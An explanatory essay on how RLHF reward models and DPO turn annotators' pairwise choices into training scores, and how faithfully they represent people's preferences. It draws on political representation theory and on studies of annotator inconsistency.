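# How faithfully learned reward models represent human feedback

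## From a person's judgement to a learned score

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns one number meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Developers build reward models because they want to train systems on human judgement, but people cannot judge everything a system writes. People judge a sample of responses, and a reward model fitted to those judgements scores the rest. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It began with simulated robots and video games, and later became a common way to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. At that stage of training, the system learns about people's judgements only through the score, so it cannot learn any part of them that the score misses.

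### Fitting the score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in detail for InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers like these. The next step was to collect judgements of the model's own responses. One sample prompt in the paper is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. The model writes several responses, and an annotator (a person who judges a model's outputs to provide data for training) ranks them. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of responses, from six pairs for four responses to 36 for nine.

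Suppose response A offers five concrete suggestions, response B offers five platitudes, and the annotator prefers A. The reward model's training data then include the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice, but not the reasons for it or how much better A seemed.

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped out, so that it produces a number where it used to produce the next word. Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Under it, the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

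P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, and the chance climbs towards 100% as A pulls ahead. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices annotators actually made come out as probable as possible. In symbols, training minimises the sum, over all recorded pairs, of

loss = −log P(the response the annotator chose is preferred)

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula gives A a 0.73 chance of winning. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31, and training pushes the two scores further apart. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards each other much more strongly. Now suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair. If 73 of them choose A, the gap that minimises the total loss is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. If 90 choose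 A, it is about 2.2. So when the fit is good, the gap in score is the win rate (the share of people who prefer one response to the other) expressed on a different scale.

Only the difference between two responses' scores affects which one the model predicts a person will prefer. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt would therefore change no prediction, and OpenAI shifted its scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, because the unadjusted formula makes mistaken choices extremely rare when the difference is large, whereas real people make mistakes at some steady rate.

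The formula doesn't account for who made each choice. A split of 73 to 27 produces the same fitted gap whether everyone finds the choice close and wavers or two groups are each quite certain and disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that when people disagree, an idealised fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the others.

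### Training against the score

The developer then uses the reward model to train the language model, which in this role is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT went through 256,000 such rounds on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

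Left alone, this would drive the policy towards whatever scores highest, including text unlike anything the annotators saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − λ · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y a response that the policy π has written, and π_ref the reference model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ sets how heavily it is penalised. (Papers often write λ as β.) If the policy makes a response ten times as likely as the reference model did, the logarithm is 2.3, and at λ = 0.1 the penalty lowers the score by 0.23 points. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues,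 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was fitted to, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If A and B are equally likely under the reference model and A scores one point higher, the best policy at λ = 1 favours A by 73 to 27, which happens to match the annotators' split. At λ = 0.25 it favours A by 98 to 2. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, but because the developer has lowered the penalty λ, a preference that 27 people in 100 did not share now determines nearly every answer. Real training only approximates this optimum, but Halpern and colleagues also conclude that an error in the scores that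 looks minor when the reward model is fitted can grow large once a policy trains against it.

### Direct and mediated input

People sometimes describe any training on human preferences as direct human input. That description covers three arrangements, which differ in what happens to an output that nobody has judged.

The simplest way to train a policy on human judgement is for a person to judge every output it produces in training. Each verdict is the reward for that output and no other. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this idea to early work in which human trainers rewarded an agent themselves. Christiano and colleagues point out that in one such method, COACH, the agent learned only in the episodes where the trainer was giving feedback. This learning changes the agent's parameters, and so its behaviour on other occasions,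 but the method never estimates the trainer's verdict on something the trainer did not see. This is per-instance feedback, or direct input. The step from this to a learned score is small, and TAMER, an older relative of COACH, already fits a function to the trainer's signals.

In RLHF with a reward model, human judgement is a mediated input because it takes effect only through the model. Annotators judge a sample of outputs, and the reward model fitted to those judgements scores new outputs that no annotator will read.

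Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on annotators' choices with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classes it among "direct alignment algorithms", and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls its use of human preference data "more direct" than RLHF's. DPO does have fewer steps between the labels and the policy, but the word "direct" causes confusion because it is a poor guide to whether a person has judged the outputs.

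The derivation shows why. Rafailov and colleagues start from the best policy described above, in which probability equals the reference probability times exp(r/λ), rescaled. Read backwards, the same equation gives the score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = λ · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The leftover term is very hard to compute, but it cancels because Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. This leaves an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss in which the policy's own probabilities replace the scores, and a developer can minimise it on the labelled pairs without an explicit reward function. Suppose training has doubled the probability of A relative to the reference model and halved that of B. At λ = 1, the policy implies that people prefer A with probability 0.8. At λ = 0.1, the same shift implies only 0.53, so the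 policy must move much further to express the same preference.

A DPO-trained policy contains a reward function that can score any response, whether or not a person has judged it. Rafailov and colleagues make this point in their subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, and they prove that under mild assumptions the change of variables rules out no reward function that a Bradley–Terry fit could have found. The annotators typically compared pairs that an earlier model wrote, often for a public dataset, and they never see what the new policy writes. Unlike RLHF, DPO in its basic form does not score fresh outputs during training, so the extension from judged to unjudged cases happens inside the policy, where it is harder to inspect. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as removing the need for *explicit* reward modelling, but an implicit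 reward function remains, so DPO is also mediated input.

### Why people do not judge everything

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that using human feedback directly as the reward is "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They used a learned reward model instead, aiming to cut the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude, and asked people about less than 1% of what the agent did.

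If training produces ten million outputs and a person needs one minute to judge each, judging them all takes about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

The case for a reward model is less obvious for smaller runs. At the same one minute each, judging InstructGPT's 256,000 training responses would take about 4,300 hours, or 107 hours for each of 40 contractors, which is under three weeks of full-time work. To build the reward model, annotators ranked roughly 130,000 to 300,000 responses, at four to nine for each of 33,000 prompts. That is about as many as the model then scored in a single run. OpenAI saved labelling by reusing the model. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of three sizes with it and also used it to pick the best versions of models trained by other methods. Each new policy writes different responses, so without a reward model, people would have had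 to judge a new set for each one.

Having people score every response would also slow training. InstructGPT updated its policy after each batch of 512 responses. If forty people each spent a minute per response, scoring a batch would take about 13 minutes, and the hardware would be mostly idle during that time. Kaufmann and colleagues emphasize this point. With a reward model, training doesn't have to stop for people, unlabelled episodes become useful, and developers can test the reward model on its own. The reward model still needs a sample of human judgements, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that collecting good preference data at scale is expensive and slow.

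These are strong practical reasons, and none of them bears on whether the scores are right.

### What a reward model has to guess

Halpern and colleagues point out that a learned preference model must generalise to responses, prompts and people that are not in its data. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) shows how unusual this is by comparing it with voting. An election picks a winner from a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model has to score new responses using judgements from people who each saw a few other responses.

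A reward model inevitably has to score responses unlike those it was fitted to, because training changes what the policy writes. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved responses from models trained on demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning, and only some came from policies already trained against a reward model. A developer can have annotators compare newer responses and refit the reward model, so that for a while its training data again resembles what the policy writes.

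New prompts appear both during and after training. OpenAI's prompts were over 96% English and came mainly from people trying out its models on a test page, while the finished system receives whatever its users type. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe reward models as built from the pooled preferences of many crowdworkers "to rate any piece of text", which is a very broad claim to base on tens of thousands of prompts.

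To test how well reward models predict new annotators' choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others. Training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a new annotator's choices nearly as well as another annotator would have. But all five groups came from the same pool of contractors, whom OpenAI had selected partly for agreeing with its own researchers, so the experiment gives little evidence about users with different backgrounds. The paper acknowledges that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly OpenAI's annotators and researchers.

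### Where reward models stand in 2026

A reward model fitted to human comparisons is now one source of reward among several. In mathematics and programming, a developer can often skip human preferences and check an answer automatically against a known solution or a set of tests. For open-ended tasks, a language model can apply a rubric, a list of written criteria, and combine the results into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026) lists human feedback, automatically checked rewards and rubrics as ways of training language models after their initial training on text. In AI feedback, another option, a language model makes the comparisons and people supply only the written principles it applies. Halpern and colleagues observe that choosing those principles also requires merging people's preferences, this time about principles rather than outputs.

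It is hard for outsiders to tell how many leading developers still fit a reward model to human comparisons. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers had seldom released these models or evaluated them rigorously. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues treats the human-preference reward model as the standard pipeline. This shows that researchers still study it, but not how much any given product depends on it.

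At least one large developer has stopped using the conventional reward model that outputs a single score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, where developers have traditionally relied on RLHF, the language model in training judges its own responses, reasoning about each one with the help of a rubric. DeepSeek trains the model's judging and writing together. The company reports better performance from "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", which the model generalises to other tasks through its own reasoning. Fewer human judgements are therefore applied to more outputs than before, by the same model that produces those outputs.

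## What it means to represent people's preferences faithfully

A reward model could be faithful in any of five senses. It might predict individual people's choices, rank responses as the group would, or preserve the spread of opinion. Training against it might lead to responses that people value highly on average. The people who supply the judgements might have real authority over the result. A reward model can succeed in one sense and fail in another, even in a very small case.

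### Five meanings of "faithful"

Suppose someone tells an AI system that their dog has died and asks how to dispose of its leftover medicine. Response A gives instructions in three lines. Response B gives the same instructions after two sentences of sympathy. A hundred people each choose the response they value more. Sixty mildly prefer A because it is shorter, and on a scale from 0 to 10 they would give A a 7 and B a 6. The other forty find A cold, and would give A a 2 and B an 8. The training data contain only the choices, which are 60 for A and 40 for B.

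A well-fitted reward model scores A about 0.41 higher than B, which corresponds to a 60% win rate under the Bradley–Terry model. This predicts the group's split exactly, but it predicts individual labels much less well, because the model's best guess for every person is A, which is wrong 40% of the time. No score that ignores who is judging could do better on this pair. Accuracy on individual labels is the easiest kind of faithfulness to measure, because the developer already has the labels.

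The reward model also ranks the two responses as the group would, if the group decides by majority. With three or more responses, the group's ranking is ambiguous because several reasonable ways of combining individual rankings can disagree. An idealised reward model ranks by average win rate, which is only one of these ways. Dai and Fleisig call it by its name in voting theory, the Borda count.

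The same reward model fails if we judge it by average value. The hundred people would give A an average of 5.0 and B an average of 6.8, so training pushes the policy towards A, the response they value less on average. The choices show which response each person preferred but not how strongly. Researchers call a method's worst-case loss in average value its distortion. Unlike the others, this meaning of "faithful" assumes that one person's 8 and another person's 6 are on the same scale.

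The scores for this pair preserve the split of opinion, since a gap of 0.41 converts back into 60%, but the trained policy may lose it. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, the best policy writes A 98% of the time, and the forty people who wanted some sympathy almost never get it. The scores also don't show whether those forty are scattered at random or are everyone in the pool who has lost a pet. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, in *SharedRep-RLHF*, argue that a single reward model for all annotators misses differences of opinion between sub-populations and inadvertently favours the dominant groups.

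None of this gives the hundred people any authority. The developer can discard their choices, or decide that its assistant should always be brief, and they would probably never find out. People can also receive the higher average value without having authority, or have authority without receiving it. A developer could deliver the average of 6.8 by guessing B without asking anyone, while a binding vote on these preferences would select A, which has the lower average.

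### Pitkin's four kinds of representation

Political theorists have worked on a similar problem for much longer, since a legislature also stands in for people who cannot all be there. Most start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin defines representing as "making present again". The represented are absent, but something about them has to count in the decision. In RLHF, the absent people are those who would have judged a new response, and the score is supposed to make their judgement count. Pitkin distinguishes four kinds of representation, and a reward model would have to do something different to satisfy each.

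Formalistic representation concerns how a representative is authorised, for example by election, and held to account, for example through voters' power to remove them. It sets no standard for how well the representative behaves in between. A reward model satisfies neither condition, because the people it represents can't put it in place or dismiss it. The developer decides to fit the model, picks the annotators and chooses when to replace it. Annotators supply labels, but they don't vote on whether the model should represent anyone, and people who only use the finished system may have supplied nothing.

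Accountability can take forms other than elections. The encyclopedia also describes seven mechanisms that Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane identified for international bodies, including market pressure and public reputation. These two apply to AI developers, since customers can leave and journalists can criticise, but they act on the company and its product as a whole. A user who switches to another assistant after a cold reply cannot show that the reward model was the cause.

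In descriptive representation, the more accurately a representative resembles the people they represent, the better. By this standard, a reward model's judgments would have to match people's within each group as well as overall. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examined how well the opinions of reward models match those of different social groups. The closeness of the match varied by model, but the groups' relative standing stayed consistent across models. Switching reward models is therefore unlikely to help the groups that the models match worst.

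Pitkin thought people should choose representatives for what they do, not what they look like, and that the descriptive view left no room for accountability. The philosopher Iris Marion Young pointed out that a Latino representative might represent straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian Latinos. Fitting a separate reward model for each group has the same problem, because each model still averages over the members of its group.

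Symbolic representation depends on whether people accept the representative as standing for them. A reward model with quite inaccurate scores could meet this standard if people accepted it. But people cannot accept a representative they have never heard of, and few users are likely to know that a reward model exists.

The philosopher Wendy Salkin's account of informal representation, as summarised in the encyclopedia, is closer to what happens in practice. Someone becomes an informal representative when an audience treats them as speaking for a group, even though nobody elected or formally selected them, and they may not know it has happened. Annotators fit this description well, because the developer, as their audience, treats their choices as good evidence of what users want. So annotators, or a model fitted to their choices, may represent users without having been elected. But Salkin stresses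 that an audience's treatment is not authorisation, so they can have a representative's influence without anyone having granted them a mandate.

Pitkin defines substantive representation as acting "in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". To meet this definition, a reward model would have to steer the policy towards responses that are good for people, and people's objections would have to be able to change the reward model. The represented need not give instructions constantly, but Pitkin requires their wishes to be "potentially there and potentially relevant". A reward model falls short of this between refits, because an objection raised halfway through a training run would not change any score unless the developer stopped to collect new judgements.

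### Delegates and trustees

People's wishes can conflict with their interests, and political thinkers have long disagreed about which a representative should follow. A delegate does what the represented want, while a trustee acts on an independent view of what is good for them. The best-known defence of the trustee is the politician Edmund Burke's 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which replied to a colleague who had spoken in favour of binding instructions from voters. Burke said that a representative should give constituents' wishes "great weight" but also owes them his judgement. He argued that lawmaking is a matter of reasoning, and that binding instructions put the decision before the discussion and leave it to people who are perhaps 300 miles from the arguments. Pitkin explains that for Burke an interest has an "objective, impersonal, unattached reality". On that view, a representative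 could be right about voters' interests when the voters are wrong.

Burke also conceded that if government were purely a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail over his. How much sympathy to put in a reply about a dead dog is largely a matter of will in this sense. But people's preferences have little bearing on whether it is safe to flush the dog's medicine down the toilet. The reward model returns one number for the whole reply, which addresses both questions.

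The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names James Madison as the thinker most associated with the delegate position, but his own text fits that label only in part. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), Madison defines a republic by "the delegation of the Government" to a few elected citizens. By this he means handing over the work of governing, and he doesn't say that representatives must follow instructions. His view is close to Burke's in that he hopes elected representatives will "refine and enlarge the public views" and thinks their decisions may serve the public good better than those the people would make if they met in person.

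Madison worried about biased or corrupt representatives much more than Burke seems to in his speech. He warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". His remedy was a large republic with many competing interests, where a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing others. If it does share one, its members will find it harder to discover their strength and act together. A large and varied pool of annotators might make a shared motive less likely, but RLHF removes the difficulty of acting together. The sixty people who slightly prefer the shorter reply don't have to find each other or agree on a plan, because the reward model adds up their choices and training turns a mild, scattered preference into nearly uniform behaviour.

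*The Federalist 57* (1788), generally attributed to Madison, lists what keeps representatives faithful once they are in office. They are grateful to the voters, their ambitions depend on public favour, and they and their friends must live under the laws they make. Madison considered all of this "very insufficient" without frequent elections, which force representatives to anticipate the day when voters will review their conduct. A reward model has no gratitude or ambition, faces no election, and never has to use the replies it scores.

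The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argues that the traditional contrast between delegates and trustees conflates three questions: whose good representatives aim at, whose judgement they rely on, and how much the prospect of sanctions affects their conduct. A reward model relies on other people's judgement, as a delegate does, because developers fit it to annotators' choices. But the people it represents cannot sanction it, so in that respect it is as independent as a trustee. Whose good it serves depends on which annotators the developer recruited and how the developer weighted their choices. Burke's defence of independence doesn't apply to this combination, because he defended it for a representative who hears the arguments and weighs them.

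Testing a reward model thoroughly before using it partly answers the objection that nobody can dismiss one. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that when a representative already wants what the voters want, choosing the right person is a more efficient use of effort than monitoring and punishing. Thorough testing would be the equivalent of that choice, which is a good reason to test reward models on many kinds of people. But in her account the voters choose, and she still expects representatives to explain their reasons. Reward models are chosen by their developers, and a conventional one produces a number without an explanation.

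### What annotators are there to do

The comparison so far has treated the reward model as the representative, but annotators may not be trying to represent anyone. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom make clear what role they intend annotators to play, and distinguishes three possibilities: extension, evidence and authority. These roles differ in what the developer should do when it disagrees with the annotators.

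Under extension, annotators apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to examine. If the developer thinks they got one wrong, it has no reason to defer to them. InstructGPT is Coyne's main example. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when hiring annotators.

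On the evidence view, annotators know or reveal something that the developer does not. Their judgements may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. A developer that disagrees with them should therefore reconsider its own belief. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants in this category because Anthropic mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter annotators by agreement.

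When annotators have authority, by contrast, their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer still thinks they are wrong. Their authority comes from representing a wider population, and Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". One example in the paper is jury learning, which predicts how each annotator would judge and lets the person running the system choose which groups decide and in what proportions. This example is debatable because whoever picks the jury keeps much of the power.

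The three roles call for different ways of collecting and using judgements. The sample instructions in this table are Coyne's.

| Role | Whom to choose | Instruction that fits | How to check answers | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Against the developer's own answers, or by agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict, treating disagreement as noise |
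| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | By agreement between annotators | One verdict is defensible |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Neither check fits | The percentage on each side |
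| Authority | A random or representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither check fits | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

The entries on checking and combining follow from what disagreement means in each role. Suppose nine annotators judge whether a dosage is correct, and each independently has a 70% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 90% of the time, so combining the nine answers into one verdict loses little information and reduces error. If the annotators are instead judging whether the reply about the dog is too cold, a 60–40 split in a representative sample is itself the finding, and a developer that removed annotators for disagreeing with the majority would lose information it had paid to collect.

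Under authority, the developer needs a moral argument for its way of combining answers. Coyne notes that people often accept majority rule even when they lose, particularly if they vote on many issues and can expect to win some of the votes. That justification weakens if the same forty people lose on every prompt.

Vague instructions can unintentionally mix the roles. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator could apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. If annotators apply different standards, the reward model learns from answers to different questions. The difference in standards may also partly explain why annotators disagree so often.

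### When annotators have authority

Being hired to label an AI system's outputs doesn't give a lone contractor authority over the system. Coyne proposes two conditions for such authority. The annotators must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer must consent to their authority. The first condition draws on philosophers who argue for choosing legislators by lottery. Coyne suggests that people might object to obeying one randomly chosen stranger but would find a representative group easier to accept. *Representative Social Choice* presents a theoretical framework for using samples when there are too many people and issues to consult everyone on everything. Its examples include jury trials, legislation and the training of language models.

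In Pitkin's formalistic representation, the represented authorise their representative. The second condition reverses the direction of consent, because the developer agrees to let the annotators bind it and the public doesn't agree to anything. Coyne acknowledges that nobody except the designers has consented to the annotators' authority.

One of the three objections Coyne answers is that "authority" is too grand a word for people clicking on responses at a computer. Coyne replies that it means only the ability to give others somewhat binding reasons that don't depend on being right. Another objection is that annotators seem to be giving evidence when they judge whether something is harmful or helpful. Coyne replies that many prompts are so open-ended, and many cases so hard, that answering is closer to making a decision than reporting a fact. A question such as "which do you prefer?" need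 not be a request for evidence.

The last objection is that annotators cannot have independent authority, because the developer designs the process and the annotators answer to the developer. Coyne replies that institutions can delegate power to bodies that operate at arm's length, as governments do with independent agencies. This shows that such authority is possible, but not that annotators usually have it. An independent agency typically has a legal status that makes it hard for a government to ignore its decisions. By contrast, a developer can usually drop a batch of labels, or retrain without it, and tell nobody, which leaves annotators with very little authority.

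Coyne's conditions do not cover how the reward model extends annotators' decisions to new cases. Even if those decisions bind the developer, the reward model still determines the scores for every case the annotators did not judge. When a court misreads a law, a legislature can notice and pass a clearer one. Annotators would need some way to review and correct the scores to have comparable control over the reward model.

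### A representative pool that applies company policy

Suppose a developer recruits 1,000 annotators who match the national population in age, sex, income and region. It shows them the two replies about the dog's medicine and asks which better fits the company's policy of keeping replies as short as possible. A wins by 950 votes to 50, with some of its votes coming from people who would rather have received B.

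By the usual measure, this reward model is better than the earlier one, since it predicts 95% of individual labels for this pair, up from 60%. The gap between the scores has also grown, from 0.41 to 2.9. But the model has learned how people interpret a policy rather than what they want. The annotator pool still resembles the population, but this no longer matters because the instructions have each annotator judge on the company's behalf. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent", since annotators who represent the public need to be independent of the developer's wishes.

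Such a mixture also makes it easy to mislead people. The developer could truthfully announce that a representative sample of 1,000 people had chosen the shorter reply, and many readers would conclude that the public had decided. Coyne warns that such claims can appear to shift responsibility for harm away from the developer when the developer has kept control.

If the policy is instead to avoid whatever the community finds offensive, the developer's own preference is to follow the community's view, and a pool that mirrors the community is the right one to ask. Coyne allows this as an exception in which extension uses the methods of evidence. The annotators still have no authority, because the developer can change the policy at any time.

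A representative public body could also write the policy. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, members of the public choose the principles and a language model applies them. Whoever applies the policy would then be extending the public body's judgement, and any authority would belong to that body. The people or models applying the policy would need to understand it and apply it as the body intended, but they would not need to resemble the population.

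Coyne recommends that developers collect different kinds of judgement separately rather than look for one role that suits them all. Factual accuracy calls for evidence from people who know the subject, and offensiveness calls for evidence about the community. Coyne favours giving a representative group authority over politically controversial questions. Coyne leaves tone mostly to the developer, because a company has an interest in how its own product sounds. By that standard, the forty people who wanted sympathy have no claim to it, though the developer may still want to know how they feel. That conclusion is harder to accept when the difference in tone matters as much to people as it does in this example.

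Separating the judgements also leaves the developer with several scores to combine into a single training signal, so someone has to decide how much weight to give tone relative to accuracy. Coyne says the developer must choose among the same three roles for that decision too.

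## Whether a single judgement is faithful to the person who gives it

A single judgement may not reflect what the annotator thinks. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. If annotators do the same, some of a reward model's errors come from its training data and not from how it extends judgements to new outputs.

### What an annotator's choice can mean

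Suppose an annotator compares the two replies about the dead dog's medicine and chooses B, the one that offers sympathy. The training data record that choice the same way whatever the reason for it.

The annotator may not care either way, and may have clicked on B because the task required a click. Such an answer is a non-attitude, an idea that comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. He examined surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions over four years (*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, 1964). On some issues, people's answers shifted almost as if they were choosing at random. Answers four years apart typically matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas they should have matched less well if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion and answered anyway to oblige the interviewer.

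Some scholars dispute that unstable answers are empty. The political scientist John Zaller argued that people hold conflicting considerations on an issue and answer from whichever comes to mind. In *Belief systems today*, a review of the research that followed Converse, Kinder (2006) argues that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much attention as non-attitudes.

An annotator who has just read ten long-winded replies may decide on the spot how to weigh sympathy against brevity, and might weigh them differently tomorrow. This is a constructed preference. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no complete ranking in mind, so they build one from whatever seems relevant when someone asks. In 1971, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown that people would choose one gamble over another yet put a higher price on the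 one they had turned down. People also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. A constructed preference is real at the time, but it depends partly on how and when the person was asked.

Suppose the instructions ask which reply is more helpful. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. An annotator who reads it as "supportive" will choose the more supportive reply today and again next month. That judgement is stable and sincere, but it may not answer the question the developer meant to ask.

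The annotator may also simply believe that a grieving person deserves kindness, and would choose B no matter how or when anyone asked. People usually imagine a reward model learning from this kind of stable preference.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out which of these they have collected before deciding how to combine them. The remedies in this table follow the paper's proposals.

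| What lies behind the answer | Asked again later | Asked in equivalent words | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Changes as if at random | Changes as if at random | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | May change | Often changes | Ask about specific qualities separately |
| Unintended reading of the question | Stays the same | Usually stays the same | Define the term or rewrite the question |
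| Stable preference | Stays the same | Stays the same | Train on it, and preserve disagreement |

### Testing annotators against themselves

Telling these apart usually requires asking the same person more than once, which developers rarely do. The 73% agreement between InstructGPT's annotators, for example, does not show how often each annotator would have given the same answer again. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used two datasets in which the same people had rated similar material several times.

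For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics and were encouraged to discuss their values and controversial issues. They rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that participants didn't see. The researchers gave them no guidelines about what makes a response good.

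In the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 annotators used their own values to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They rated requests to an AI system, not its answers, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure is probably too high, because participants saw up to four models' answers to their opening prompt, and a person who gives 80 to a good answer and 40 to a poor one is not being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 136 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs more closely and found that only 65 involved identical responses,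 and only 44 of those came from the same model.

Those 44 cases are better evidence. In each, one person scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four looked like mistakes, such as giving a middling score to a response that merely repeated the prompt, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. The constructed preferences include one person's scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. That person may have found the answer balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

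The classification depends on the researchers' interpretation, because nobody asked the annotators what they were thinking. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes where they could not imagine anyone having a preference, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases of small talk fell into that category. A greeting might also get different scores depending on the responses beside it. Since the researchers classified only inconsistent cases, the results cannot show how common non-attitudes are overall.

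Before their conversations, PRISM participants said how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity, but these answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this. Whatever the cause, training on the survey answers could produce a different assistant than training on the ratings.

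PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be equivalent, which makes it possible to test whether wording changes an annotator's score. An annotator's scores for the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

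In four other pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues thought one request was clearly more harmful. About 8% of the time, annotators rated the other request more harmful by over 15 points. Some of them may have had a reason. In one pair, both requests are about objects that people use to injure themselves, but one adds that the writer wants to avoid the risks. The researchers expected this to make the request seem less harmful, but an annotator could reasonably suspect a pretext.

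Carelessness is a simpler explanation for much of this, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and subject in ways that inattention would not fully explain.

### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. If the filter removes only noise, developers who treat all annotators alike are training on many wrong verdicts, but the details of the analysis support a weaker conclusion.

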